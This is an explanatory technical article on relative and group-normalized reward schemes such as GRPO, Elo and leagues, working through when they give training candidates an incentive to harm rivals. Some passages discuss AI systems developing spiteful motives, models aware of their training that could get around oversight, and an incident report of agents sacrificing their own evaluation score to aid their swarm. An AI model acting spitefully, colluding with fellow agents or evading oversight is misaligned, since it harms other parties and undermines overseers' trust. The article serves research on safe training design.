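# Incentive effects of relative and group-normalized rewards in training populations

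## Absolute and relative scoring

Relative scoring means judging a candidate by how it does against other candidates rather than against a fixed standard. Teachers who grade on a curve do this, as do chess federations that rate players by wins and losses. The practice is common in machine learning. Some methods for training language models compare several answers to the same question and reinforce those that score above the group's average. Game-playing systems often learn by playing one another, and evolutionary methods rank a set of candidate programs and copy the best.

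Comparing candidates is often easier than measuring each one on an absolute scale, and it cancels out some noise. If a question is hard, every answer to it scores badly, and comparing each score with the average removes the effect of the difficulty. But a candidate's relative score can rise either because it did better or because the others did worse. Candidates can raise their relative scores only by improving unless they can affect one another's results, in which case the scoring may also reward a candidate for making the others do worse.

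### Policies, rewards and populations

A policy is the rule a system uses to choose its outputs or actions, and is now usually a neural network. A rollout is one answer or episode sampled from a policy during training, and a reward is a number that grades it. An absolute reward, such as the 1 or 0 returned by a program that checks a sum, does not depend on how any other candidate did. A relative score depends on the results of other candidates, called comparators. The training population is the whole set of candidates that a method compares and selects from. Its members may be rollouts of a single policy, separate networks, programs or animals.

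Scores act on a population in two ways, one of which is through gradient updates that change the policy itself. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the procedure for a language model. The model generates a batch of completions, a second model scores them, and the training step shifts the first model's parameters to make the tokens (word pieces) of good completions more likely. In the simplest version, the shift for each completion is proportional to its advantage, which is the reward minus some baseline. Completions with a positive advantage become more likely, and those with a negative advantage become less likely.

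Selection changes how many copies of a candidate there are, but not how the candidate works. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) combined selection with gradient updates in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*. Each network learned by gradient steps, and periodically a weak network copied the parameters and training settings of a stronger one, with random changes to the settings. They tried several copying rules. Under truncation selection, a network in the bottom 20% of the ranking copies one drawn at random from the top 20%. Under a binary tournament, a network draws one other member at random and copies it if that member scored better. Both rules depend only on which network scored higher, whereas a gradient update depends on the size of the advantage.

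### The scoring schemes

Take a group of K candidates. Let r be the absolute reward of one of them and m the mean reward of the K − 1 others. The plainest relative score is the distance from the others' mean:

r − m

Many methods subtract M, the mean reward of the whole group of K candidates, from a candidate's reward r, instead of subtracting m, the mean reward of the other K − 1 candidates. The choice matters little, because r − M equals (K − 1)/K times (r − m). *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) presents the two versions as equivalent forms of one estimator.

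A standardized score also divides by s, the standard deviation of the group's rewards, as in the formula that *ADHint* (2025) gives for GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widespread method for training language models:

(r − M) / s

If all rewards are equal, s is zero and the fraction is undefined. The version in *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) therefore adds a small constant to the denominator, so every score in such a group is zero.

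Rank is a candidate's position in the order, with 1 for the best, and tied candidates can share the average of the places they occupy. Rank does not reflect the size of a lead, so a lead of one point counts as much as a lead of a thousand. A tournament compares candidates in pairs, and the results are usually summarized as a win rate, the share of comparisons won, with a draw counting as half a win. Some tournaments reward only the overall winner.

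An Elo rating, after the chess master Arpad Elo, turns wins and losses into a number that predicts future results. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, the expected score of A (the chance of a win plus half the chance of a draw) is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Suppose A stands at 1600 and B at 1400. The exponent is −200/400, or −0.5, and 10 to that power is 0.316, so A's expected score is 1/1.316, about 0.76. After the game A's rating moves by a fixed step times the surprise:

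new R_A = R_A + step × (S_A − E_A)

where S_A is 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. With a step of 32, a common value in chess, A gains 7.7 points by winning and loses 24.3 by losing. B's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction. Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, used this update to decide which of 32 football-playing agents should copy which. An agent copied a randomly drawn other when its expected score against that agent fell below 0.47, a gap of only about 21 rating points. The number describes a player within a pool. As Liu and colleagues point out, someone who always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors reaches a high Elo rating if the organisers add enough players of scissors.

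A league is a stored, growing set of opponents that agents train against, including past versions of the agents. An agent's score is its average chance of winning, weighted by how often it faces each opponent. Leagues often contain exploiters, which are agents meant to find weaknesses in others. For each side of a two-sided game, the league in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a main agent, a main exploiter that trains against that agent, and two league exploiters that train against the whole league.

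Most of these scores are constant-sum. Distances from the mean add up to zero, the ranks of four candidates always add up to ten, and an Elo update gives one player the points it takes from the other. A population can therefore get much better or worse without changing the total of its relative scores.

### One harmful move under each scheme

Four learners have 10 points each. One of them can make a move that reduces its own points by 1 and one rival's by 8, leaving the mover with 9, the rival with 2 and the two bystanders with 10 each. The table gives the mover's score before and after the move, first in this group and then in a group of only the mover and the rival. For win rate and Elo, each pair plays one match, the learner with more points wins, and all ratings start equal.

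| Scheme | Four learners | Two learners |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute reward | 10 → 9 | 10 → 9 |
| Distance from the others' mean | 0 → +1.67 | 0 → +7 |
| Standardized score | 0 → +0.37 | 0 → +1 |
| Rank (1 is best) | 2.5 → 3 | 1.5 → 1 |
| Win rate | 50% → 33% | 50% → 100% |
| Elo change, step 32 | 0 → −16 | 0 → +16 |

Absolute reward gives a learner no incentive to make the move. Rewarding distance from the others' mean does, because the move lowers that mean from 10 to 7.33, leaving the mover's score of 9 above it by 1.67. Among four learners, ranking discourages the move, since the mover passes one rival but falls behind two bystanders and ends up third. Win rate and Elo behave the same way. In a league, the incentive depends on matchmaking. The mover now beats the injured rival and loses to everyone else, so the mover's score rises only if the league picks that rival for more than half of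 the mover's matches. With two learners, every relative scheme rewards the move.

Rank offers less protection than the table suggests, because the result there depends on the players starting in an exact tie. If harming the rival had taken no points from the mover, the mover would have stayed level with the bystanders and risen from an average place of 2.5 to 2. Caspar Oesterheld makes this point about contests between submitted programs in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*. An entrant that can harm an opponent undetected and without losing points has no reason to do so if prizes are proportional to points, but always has one if prizes go by rank, and may even accept a small loss to do it. If the starting points are changed to 12 for the rival, 10 for the mover and 5 for each bystander, the original move lifts the mover from second place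 to first, even after the points it gives up. A rule that only discards the last of the four would reward the original move even from the tie, since the mover's chance of removal falls from one in four to zero.

### Four questions about a training set-up

How closely a real training method resembles this example depends first on whether and how a candidate can change a comparator's own result. A good answer always lowers its neighbours' relative scores a little, but this is harmless because the candidate gained by being good. The problem arises when the candidate can also affect the comparator's own result. This can happen through a shared environment, as when two agents draw on one supply of food; through a shared judge, whose opinion of one answer affects its opinion of the next; or through the scoring rule itself, as with a bonus for answers that differ from the rest of the group. When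 a program checks each answer to a mathematics problem separately, the learner in the example has no way to change a comparator's result.

If the comparators are copies of the same policy, the attacker and its victim learn the same thing from each update. Suppose each of the four learners strikes the next one round a circle. Each loses 1 point for striking and 8 for being struck, so all four end with 1 point and every distance from the mean returns to zero. A learner that then stops striking has 2 points, but the others average 3.67, so it falls 1.67 below them. The incentive to strike therefore remains even after the whole population has fallen from 10 points to 1, and the relative scores do not show that drop.

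The number of comparators sets the price at which harm pays. If a move costs the mover c and one rival h, the mover's distance from the others' mean changes by

−c + h/(K − 1)

which is positive only if h is more than K − 1 times c. The move in the example pays in any group of up to eight learners, breaks even at nine and loses from ten onwards. Oesterheld notes the same tendency in contests, where two entrants face a purely zero-sum game and a randomly chosen opponent in a large field is seldom a relevant rival. The head count can mislead, though. If only two entrants have a real chance of first place and can recognise each other, they are back in the two-player game whatever the size of the field.

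The last question is whether the update credits a candidate for the change it causes in others, and with which sign. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, reduce the answer to one number. They split the effect of a response into its own value, the reward it can expect for itself, and its externality, the total reward its groupmates can expect given that response. Training then strengthens a response according to

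own value + α × externality

An update that optimizes the group's total reward has α = +1. An update with a baseline independent of the group has α = 0, which gives no weight to the effect on others. Subtracting the group's mean gives α = −1/(K − 1), so harm to others counts in a response's favour. The harmful move changes the mover's own reward by −1 and the externality by −8, so it is worth −9 under the first rule, −1 under the second and +1.67 under the third, which is the figure in the table. When no response can affect another's reward, the externality is constant and α does not affect the direction of training. Gao and colleagues connect the negative weight with M. E. Schaffer's 1988 model of selection by relative payoff in finite populations.

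### Incentives, behaviour and motives

This arithmetic shows only that an incentive exists. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes between incentives that are present, revealed and pursued. An incentive is present if the behaviour would raise performance. It is revealed to a learner if that learner, given enough capacity and training experience, would come to show the behaviour more often than chance. The learner pursues it if it actually behaves that way. A learner may fail to pursue a revealed incentive because its network is too small, it has too little data, the behaviour is too hard to discover, another way of scoring is more rewarding, or it has bad luck. With gradient updates, a rollout must also happen to include the harmful move before training can make that move more likely.

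One part of a training method can also respond to an incentive that another part ignores. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends news and is rewarded for predicting clicks. It could earn more reward by driving away users who are hard to predict. A learner that counts only its immediate reward does not take that later benefit into account, but a selection step that compares several such learners after a while copies whichever one has ended up with users who are easier to predict. The absence of harmful behaviour in an experiment is thus weak evidence that the scoring is safe, because a larger model, a longer run or an added round of selection may bring the behaviour out with no change to the reward.

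Behaviour is spiteful, whatever its motive, when a candidate accepts a loss to itself while causing a larger loss to another candidate, as in the example. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, use "spite" more narrowly to mean an intrinsic motivation to frustrate the preferences of others. They argue that selecting the highest-scoring agent could produce this motivation, because hurting the others raises an agent's chance of being selected, and they suggest selecting on absolute performance wherever candidates interact. They present this as a hypothesis about training and report no experiment on it. The word "sabotage" is similarly ambiguous. *ROTATE* (2025), a paper on training agents to work with unfamiliar teammates, treats sabotage as a property of the training objective and not of the policy, because the word suggests intent. In the broader sense,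 sabotage is any action that improves one's own standing by lowering a rival's performance, whether or not the saboteur also loses something.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes reinforcement learning as strengthening whatever patterns inside a network led to the rewarded actions, and quite different motivations can fit the same rewards equally well. The harmful move could come from a learner that aims for a high relative score, from one that aims to hurt rivals, or from a narrow habit that involves no representation of rivals. One way to separate these would be to switch to absolute reward, tell the learner, and watch what it does before any further training. A learner that aimed for a high score should stop, since the move now loses it a point and gains it nothing. A learner that valued the harm itself would have no reason to stop, and a habit would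 probably persist too, so telling those two apart would take further tests.

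## GRPO on problems with independent answers

Training a language model on mathematics problems is the simplest use of a group-relative score. The model writes several answers to each problem, each in a separate context. A program checks each answer against the known solution, so no answer can affect another's reward.

### The update step by step

The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced GRPO in 2024 for mathematical reasoning, and the method spread after DeepSeek used it to train its reasoning model R1. Unlike the older PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), GRPO doesn't need a second network to predict rewards. One update on one problem works as follows.

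1. The current policy writes K answers, often 8 or 16, each sampled independently.
2. The checker gives each answer a reward r, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The trainer gives each answer its standardized score, (r − M)/s, as its advantage.
4. Every token of an answer receives that answer's advantage.
5. The trainer updates the parameters in proportion to these advantages.

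The last step relies on the score function, ∇ log π(y), where π(y) is the probability that the policy writes answer y. Despite its name it has nothing to do with marks. It is the direction in parameter space that raises the log-probability of y fastest. Leaving aside a correction for length, the update is the group's average of advantage times score function:

(1/K) × Σ advantage × ∇ log π(y)

Full GRPO also has a clipping rule, which limits the effect of large changes in token probabilities when the trainer takes several steps on the same answers, and an optional penalty that keeps the policy close to a reference model. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) leave out both because neither enters the calculation of the advantages. The derivations below also leave them out.

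### Why subtracting the group mean does no harm

Suppose the trainer subtracts from the reward of answer y a number b that does not depend on y. This adds −b ∇ log π(y) to the update, and the expected value of that addition is zero, because

E[b ∇ log π(y)] = b Σ π(y) ∇ log π(y) = b Σ ∇π(y) = b ∇1 = 0

The second equality holds because the gradient of a quantity's logarithm is the quantity's gradient divided by the quantity. The third holds because the probabilities of all possible answers add to 1 whatever the parameters are. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives this proof token by token for language models, and *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) has a short version.

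A policy with a single parameter shows the cancellation. Suppose it answers correctly with probability 0.25, and its score function is +0.75 for a right answer and −0.25 for a wrong one. The score function's average is then 0.25 × 0.75 − 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.

The number b can itself be random. Let m be the mean reward of the other K − 1 answers. With those answers fixed, m is constant while y varies, so the expected addition is zero, and it stays zero after averaging over the other answers. Subtracting m therefore changes the noise in the update but not its expected value. The proof fails if y can affect the other rewards, as it can when the reward depends on the rest of the group or when rollouts share an environment.

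GRPO subtracts M, which depends on y because it includes the answer's own reward. But r − M is always (K − 1)/K times r − m, so this only shortens the step, to 3/4 of its length in a group of four and 7/8 in a group of eight, and a higher learning rate makes up for it. The same update can be written as an average over all pairs of answers, where a pair with equal rewards contributes nothing and a mixed pair shifts probability from the wrong answer to the right one. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) classifies GRPO's gradient as a U-statistic, the statistical term for such an average.

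### A group of four

Suppose one answer in a group of four is right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433, so the right answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If two were right, the mean and standard deviation would both be 0.5, and each right answer would have an advantage of 1.00. In general, a right answer's advantage is √((1 − q)/q), where q is the share of the group that is right. *Group Entropy-Controlled Policy Optimization* (Cheng, Lyu et al., 2026) plots the advantages in the first batch of a mixed training run. In physics, where the model was right 48% of the time, the advantages were nearly symmetric. In instruction following, where it was right 16% of the time, most answers had small negative advantages and the few right ones were extreme outliers.

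So an answer's advantage does rise when the others fail. But what the policy learns depends on the difference between the advantage an answer gets if it is right and the advantage it would get if it were wrong, with the other answers held fixed.

| How many of the other three are right | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 | 0 | 1.73 |
| 1 | 1.00 | −0.58 | 1.58 |
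| 2 | 0.58 | −1.00 | 1.58 |
| 3 | 0 | −1.73 | 1.73 |

When more of the others fail, both columns rise, so the difference between them, which is the gain from being right, hardly changes. Without the division by s, that difference would be exactly 0.75 in every row.

Now suppose that some answers contain a passage meant to confuse other solvers, but no other solver reads it. If the policy solves the problem half the time, a right answer's advantage averages 0.81 over the possible results of the other three answers, whether or not it contains the passage. Training may occasionally make the policy more likely to write the passage because it appeared in a group where the other answers were mostly wrong. But the passage is just as likely to appear in a group where they were mostly right, so these effects cancel over many groups. If writing the passage makes the answer wrong more often, training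 makes the policy less likely to write it.

The policy also gains nothing by failing on purpose in some answers so that the rest stand out. Bay and Yearick prove that with right-or-wrong rewards the update on a mixed group equals

s × (average score function of the right answers − average score function of the wrong answers)

A habit of deliberate failure would occur in the wrong answers, and the update would make it less likely.

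### What dividing by the standard deviation changes

Let p be the probability that the policy solves a given problem. The expected reward is p, so subtracting the mean alone gives an expected update proportional to ∇p. In a very large group M is close to p and s is close to √(p(1 − p)), so the normalized update approaches

∇p / √(p(1 − p))

The derivative of 2·arcsin√p with respect to p is 1/√(p(1 − p)), so by the chain rule the normalized update is the gradient of 2·arcsin√p. Training therefore maximizes the average of 2·arcsin√p over the problems instead of the average of p. In *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, Davis and Recht (2025) derive this limit and an exact formula for groups of any size.

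The change gives more weight to very hard and very easy problems. In the limit of large groups, a small improvement in p counts 2.3 times as much on a problem the policy solves 5% of the time as on one it solves half the time. Groups used in practice are far from this limit, and the exact formula gives a ratio of only 1.33 for groups of eight and 1.06 for groups of four.

Every one of these objectives rises with p, so no group size gives the policy an incentive to fail. For a single problem, they all have the same optimum. Davis and Recht add that a policy expressive enough to solve every problem would also reach the same solution under each objective, so the weighting matters mainly for the course of training and for policies that cannot solve every problem. They see no reason to prefer any of the rescalings to plain p.

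Even with normalization, a group of answers has no effect on the policy if they all receive the same reward, whether they all fail or all succeed. For a group of K answers to a problem that the model solves with probability p, the chance of this is p^K + (1 − p)^K, or 66% for a problem solved 5% of the time in groups of eight. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with success rates for Llama-3.1-8B over 64 attempts. In groups of eight, 44% of the problems would produce no update. In groups of 64, 17% still would, and 11.2% of the problems had been solved either every time or never in the recorded attempts. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards groups with identical rewards and samples more problems to replace them.

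They also simulated training on 6,000 artificial problems with difficulties taken from Big-Math, using groups of eight answers. Dividing by the standard deviation raised the share of the total update that went to problems solved less than 10% or more than 90% of the time from 14.3% to 17.0%. After 150 steps, the hardest quarter had a mean success rate of 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it. Some of that gap may come from bigger steps, since the standard deviation is never above 0.5 and dividing by it at least doubles every advantage. Each simulated problem also had its own parameter, so progress on one could not affect another, whereas in a language model it can.

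Liu, Chen and colleagues treat the extra weight on extreme problems as a bias and drop the division that causes it in a variant called Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right". They also stop dividing each answer's contribution by its length. In the original GRPO, that division gives a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens a tenth of the penalty per token that a wrong answer of 100 tokens gets, which favours short right answers and long wrong ones. The team trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on competition problems with both methods. With GRPO, answers kept getting longer even after the reward had begun to level off. Dr. GRPO limited this growth, and wrong answers on the test problems were much shorter. The experiment removed both divisors at once, so it does not measure their separate effects, but the length divisor probably caused the long wrong answers because it reduces their penalty per token.

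### Graded rewards, merged rewards and forecasts

Normalization only changes how much each problem counts when rewards are right-or-wrong, but with graded rewards it can also change which answers the policy prefers. In a group of two, the better answer always has an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1, however much their rewards differ. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) shows that GRPO then favours answers according to their chance of beating another answer from the same policy, much as methods based on pairwise preferences do. In very large groups, it favours answers according to their expected reward divided by the standard deviation of the current policy's rewards.

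The two criteria can favour different methods. Suppose method A always earns 0.5, while method B earns 0.6 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise. B averages 0.42 but beats A 70% of the time, so GRPO with groups of two favours B. Subtracting the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation favours A. The answers here don't affect each other, so relative scoring can pull training away from the intended reward even where sabotage is impossible.

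Normalization also hides differences between answers when the trainer adds several rewards together. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two answers that can each earn one point for correctness and one for format. If the totals are 0 and 1, the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71 (they would be −1 and +1 if the standard deviation divided by K instead of K − 1). If the totals are 0 and 2, the advantages are the same, although the second answer has met both requirements. GDPO normalizes each reward separately before adding them, which gives −1.41 and +1.41 in the second case. In five runs that taught a small model to call software tools, GDPO reached higher correctness and format rewards than GRPO. Dropping the standard deviation gave similar correctness, but the format reward failed to converge. On AIME, a mathematics competition, GDPO raised accuracy over GRPO by up to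 6.3% for one model and 2.3% for another.

Normalizing each objective separately also changes the designer's weights. Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026), in *Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control*, prove that it replaces each objective's weight w with something proportional to w/s, where s is that objective's spread within the group. If two equally weighted objectives have spreads of 0.5 and 0.1, the second ends up with five-sixths of the weight. In their application, controlling a hybrid lorry engine, the six objectives are already on a common scale and a designer wants the stated weights to hold. GDPO suits problems where the raw scales mean little and each reward should have a similar influence.

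The largest measured harm from normalization is in forecasting. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to state the probability of a yes-or-no event and rewarded them with the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual result. This reward is highest on average for an honest forecast. In an artificial task with 20 categories of event, the model trained with GRPO moved to the lowest permitted probability, 0.01, for every category whose true rate was below one half, and to the highest, 0.99, for the rest. They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict the results of gene-editing experiments. Its calibration error, the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, was 0.29 with GRPO and 0.04 without GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, though the share of correct yes-or-no predictions was almost the same.

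A group of two forecasts, 0.7 and 0.9, for an event whose true chance is 0.8 shows the cause. The bolder forecast earns 0.25 more if the event happens and 1.10 less if it doesn't, so 0.7 has a very slightly higher average reward (0.8 × 0.25 is a little less than 0.2 × 1.10). Normalization turns both margins into ±1, which removes the larger penalty for overconfidence. The bolder forecast then gets an advantage of +1 80% of the time and −1 20% of the time, for an average of +0.6. The rewards in a group are correlated because the forecasts share one event, but subtracting the mean is still harmless because no forecast affects the event.

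In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extend the analysis to events with more than two outcomes. In large groups, normalization shifts the forecast that training favours for each outcome from its true probability towards that probability divided by the spread of rewards when the outcome occurs. Depending on those spreads, forecasts may become too bold, too cautious or skewed towards particular outcomes. When they trained a model to search the news and forecast events, normalization again worsened its stated probabilities but had little effect on how often its top choice was correct.

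### Hard and easy problems

*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares r − M with r − p, the advantage measured from the policy's true success rate. Over all groups the error averages zero, as the paper states, so despite its title the paper is consistent with the proof that the group mean is harmless. But only mixed groups produce an update, and their average error is not zero. On hard problems, where p is below one half, M is too high on average in these groups and the advantages are too low. On easy problems the reverse is true.

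If a problem is hard or easy enough, the error always has the same sign. A mixed group contains at least one right answer, so the group mean M is at least 1/K. If p is below 1/K, every advantage in a mixed group is therefore too low. In the paper, for groups of two to eight and uniformly distributed success rates, the chance of an underestimate is above 63% when p is below 0.5 and above 78% when p is below 0.25. The same figures hold for overestimates on easy problems. Dividing by the standard deviation does not remove the error.

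Both results hold, for example, on a problem with p = 0.1 and groups of four. Relative to the true success rate, a wrong answer's advantage is −0.10. Its estimated advantage averages −0.28 in mixed groups, but 73% of the time the other three answers are also wrong and the estimate is zero. Averaged over all groups, the estimate is −0.075, which is −0.10 times the factor of 3/4 from the proof.

Yang and colleagues emphasise that right answers to hard problems get too little credit and wrong answers to easy problems get too little penalty. In the same example, a right answer should get a credit of 0.90 but gets 0.68 in mixed groups. Almost all of that shortfall again comes from the factor of 3/4, which applies equally to every problem and does no harm.

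Selecting mixed groups also leaves the direction of the expected update unchanged. Silent groups add nothing, so for any one problem the expected update in a mixed group is the overall expected update divided by the chance that a group is mixed. In the example that chance is 34%, which makes the update 2.9 times as long. The paper's warning that models will learn too little from hard problems therefore does not follow from this bias alone. Its remedy tracks the difficulty of problems during training and gives harder ones more weight, and Yang and colleagues report gains on five mathematics benchmarks. The extra weight may well be useful even though the expected update already points the right way without it.

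### A model that understands its training

So far, this section has covered what the updates strengthen. A model that knows how GRPO works might still come to care about how it ranks among the rollouts, and would then have a reason to want the others to fail. OpenAI reports that more capable models appear more aware of their situation, which has already affected some safety test results and could in future help models get around oversight.

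In the online discussion *reward sacrifice in the hugging face incident may generalize*, one participant argues that a model does not typically compete with other versions of itself, because companies mostly reward models for their own verifiable answers. This is not quite right about the formula, since GRPO does compare an answer with others from the same policy, but it is right about the incentive, as the group of four shows. The same discussion cites a report by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, that describes agents giving up some of their own evaluation score to gain information useful to their swarm. If that behaviour is general, at least some models lean towards helping fellow agents even when it lowers their own score, which is the opposite of spite. However, this is second-hand evidence from one incident, and those agents could affect one another, unlike the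 independent answers considered here.

A model that did care about its rank could not affect the other answers while solving a mathematics problem alone. Those answers come from the same policy, so any plan it forms is likely to occur in them as well. Its best strategy is to answer correctly, just as it is for a model that only wants to be right. Training therefore does not systematically select for or against the wish to outrank others. It could still strengthen that wish by accident if thoughts about beating the competition tend to accompany more careful work.

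The objection thus has some force when applied to what the model does later, in settings where it can affect other agents. To test for such an effect, developers could train two copies of a model on the same problems, one with the group mean as its baseline and one with a baseline predicted by a separate network, and leave out the division by the standard deviation in both. The rewards and expected updates would then favour the same behaviour in both copies. The developers could tell each copy truthfully how it was trained, then place it in a task where it can lower another agent's result by accepting a worse result itself. If the copy trained with the group mean did more harm across repeated runs, that would be evidence that comparison with the group had shaped its aims, even though the comparison never rewarded harm.

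## GRPO when the reward depends on the rest of the group

Unlike most mathematics problems, a request for a joke or a holiday destination has many good answers, and a user who asks several times wants different ones. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) drew ten answers to each such prompt from each of 20 language models. It counted two answers as distinct if a user who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. GPT-4o averaged 2.88 distinct answers out of ten, and Claude 3 Opus averaged 2.04. Ordinary GRPO can make answers less varied. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), using it to train Llama-3.1-8B for quality alone reduced the count from 5.28 to 2.08.

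Developers therefore add rewards that depend on the whole group of answers. The model still writes each answer without seeing the others. But one answer can now change another's reward, so the proof that subtracting the group mean is harmless no longer holds. Gao and colleagues worked out what GRPO optimizes in this case.

### How one answer affects another's reward

DARLING, the method of Li and colleagues, multiplies each answer's quality by the share of the other answers that differ from it in meaning. Suppose two of four jokes about programming use the same pun and the other two are unique. Each punning joke differs from two of the other three, so its diversity is 2/3, while each unique joke has a diversity of 1. If the model had written the pun a third time in place of a unique joke, the first two puns would each have a diversity of 1/3, even though their text would be the same. *Creative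 Priming* (2026) uses two rewards of this form as baselines, both with the usual GRPO advantage.

Variety also helps agents. Fu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents*, rewarded a simulated household agent for completing the same task in different ways. When they later disrupted the environment, the agent succeeded 7.5 percentage points more often than one trained without that reward.

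Other rewards aim for coverage, which means having at least one answer of a certain kind in the set. A common measure is pass@k, which *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026) defines as the probability that at least one of k answers is correct. *Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) scores a set by multiplying its average correctness by the diversity of its solution strategies, so that the model keeps trying approaches that have not worked yet.

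In other tasks the answers should match a target distribution, as when a model simulates survey respondents. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) asked a model whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more. The model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, whereas 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose it. Describing the target in the prompt is not enough. *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) asked a small model to toss a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time, and the model put 68% of its probability on heads. Either result is acceptable on a single toss, so a useful reward has to depend on the share of heads among the other answers in the group.

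### The α identity

Suppose the reward treats all groupmates alike and the developer wants to maximize the expected mean reward of a group of K answers. For an answer y, let the own value own(y) be its expected reward, and let the externality ext(y) be its groupmates' total expected reward.

GRPO's advantage is r − m, apart from the constant that shortens the step. Averaging over the groupmates while y stays fixed turns r into own(y):

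E[r ∇ log π(y)] = E[own(y) ∇ log π(y)]

The baseline m is the groupmates' total reward divided by K − 1, so the same averaging gives

E[m ∇ log π(y)] = E[ext(y) ∇ log π(y)] / (K − 1)

On mathematics problems this second quantity is zero because m does not vary with y. Here it does, and the expected update for one answer becomes

E[(r − m) ∇ log π(y)] = E[(own(y) − ext(y)/(K − 1)) ∇ log π(y)]

REINFORCE, an older and simpler policy-gradient method, can use a baseline that doesn't depend on the group, such as an average over other prompts. That baseline contributes nothing on average, so only own(y) remains.

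The probability of a group is the product of its answers' probabilities, so the gradient of its logarithm is the sum of the answers' score functions. In the true gradient, each score function is multiplied by the group's total reward, which averages own(y) + ext(y) for an answer y. All three updates therefore follow own(y) + α ext(y), where α is +1 for the true gradient, 0 for REINFORCE and −1/(K − 1) for GRPO. Gao and colleagues checked the identity by enumerating every possible group for small sets of answers, and it held to within rounding error.

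GRPO's α is negative and approaches 0 as K grows, so with very large groups GRPO behaves like REINFORCE and never like the true gradient. If every answer receives the same group-wide score, ext(y) is K − 1 times own(y), and the two terms cancel. GRPO then learns nothing, as Arabi and colleagues and Fu and colleagues also point out. If the rewards in a group have a fixed total, as win rates within the group do, the two terms reinforce each other.

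One could object that a developer may want to credit each answer only for its own reward, rather than aim for the group's mean reward. That would call for α = 0. Gao and colleagues reply that neither goal calls for a negative α, and that the methods they studied are mostly judged by properties of the whole set, such as pass@k or the distance to a target distribution.

### A diversity bonus in groups of two and more

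Suppose a group of two answers has qualities q₁ and q₂, and each answer gets a bonus of λd, where d is the distance between them. Their rewards are q₁ + λd and q₂ + λd. GRPO's advantages depend only on the difference between these rewards, q₁ − q₂, so the bonus has no effect however large λ is. Being different raises both answers' rewards by the same amount, and with α = −1 the update subtracts one increase from the other.

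In a larger group, let the bonus be λ times an answer's average distance from its K − 1 groupmates. An answer's distance from each groupmate also makes up a fraction 1/(K − 1) of that groupmate's own average. Over all K − 1 groupmates, the answer therefore adds as much to their total as to its own reward. The bonus has a weight of 1 + α, which is 2 in the true gradient, 1 in REINFORCE and (K − 2)/(K − 1) in GRPO. GRPO thus keeps this fraction of the correct weight:

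(K − 2) / (2(K − 1))

The fraction is 0 for groups of two, 1/3 for four and 3/7 for eight, and it never reaches one half.

When a reward multiplies quality by diversity, the diversity term does not cancel in groups of two, but it can reward spite. Suppose each answer earns its quality times (1 + 2d), and the qualities are 0.8 and 0.6. If the answers are completely different (d = 1), the rewards are 2.4 and 1.8, and the weaker answer's advantage is −0.3. If they have the same meaning (d = 0), the rewards are 0.8 and 0.6, and its advantage is −0.1. Resembling the stronger answer raises the weaker answer's advantage, even though it lowers its reward by 1.2, because it lowers the stronger answer's by 1.6. The stronger answer's advantage is higher when the answers differ, but only because its lead is wider. Two answers of equal quality have zero advantage whether they are different or identical,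 so training moves the policy towards its best single answer.

### The claim that GRPO stays unbiased

Anschel, Shoshan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Group-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Output Diversity in Large Language Models* that rewards of this kind are compatible with GRPO. Their method, GAPO, penalizes an answer according to how common it is in the group. They say the estimator stays unbiased as long as the reward depends only on the sampled answers and does not explicitly contain the policy's parameters.

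Without that condition, the true gradient would have another term. But even with it, an update is unbiased only if it credits every answer with the group's total reward. GRPO credits each answer with only its own reward, which leaves out the externality. It then subtracts a mean that varies with the answer, which brings the externality back with the wrong sign.

GAPO nevertheless worked well in Gao and colleagues' experiments. They trained models to pick an item from a list, and the models then picked almost evenly from lists on new subjects. When they asked a 32-billion-parameter model 500 times for a city, a celebrity or some other item, it gave 147 different answers on average, up from 24 before training. This is compatible with the identity. They report using groups of 32, which keep 15/31 of the penalty. The items on a list are all equally good, so an even choice is the best policy as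 long as the penalty has any positive weight. The missing weight matters when some answers are better than others or when the target is uneven.

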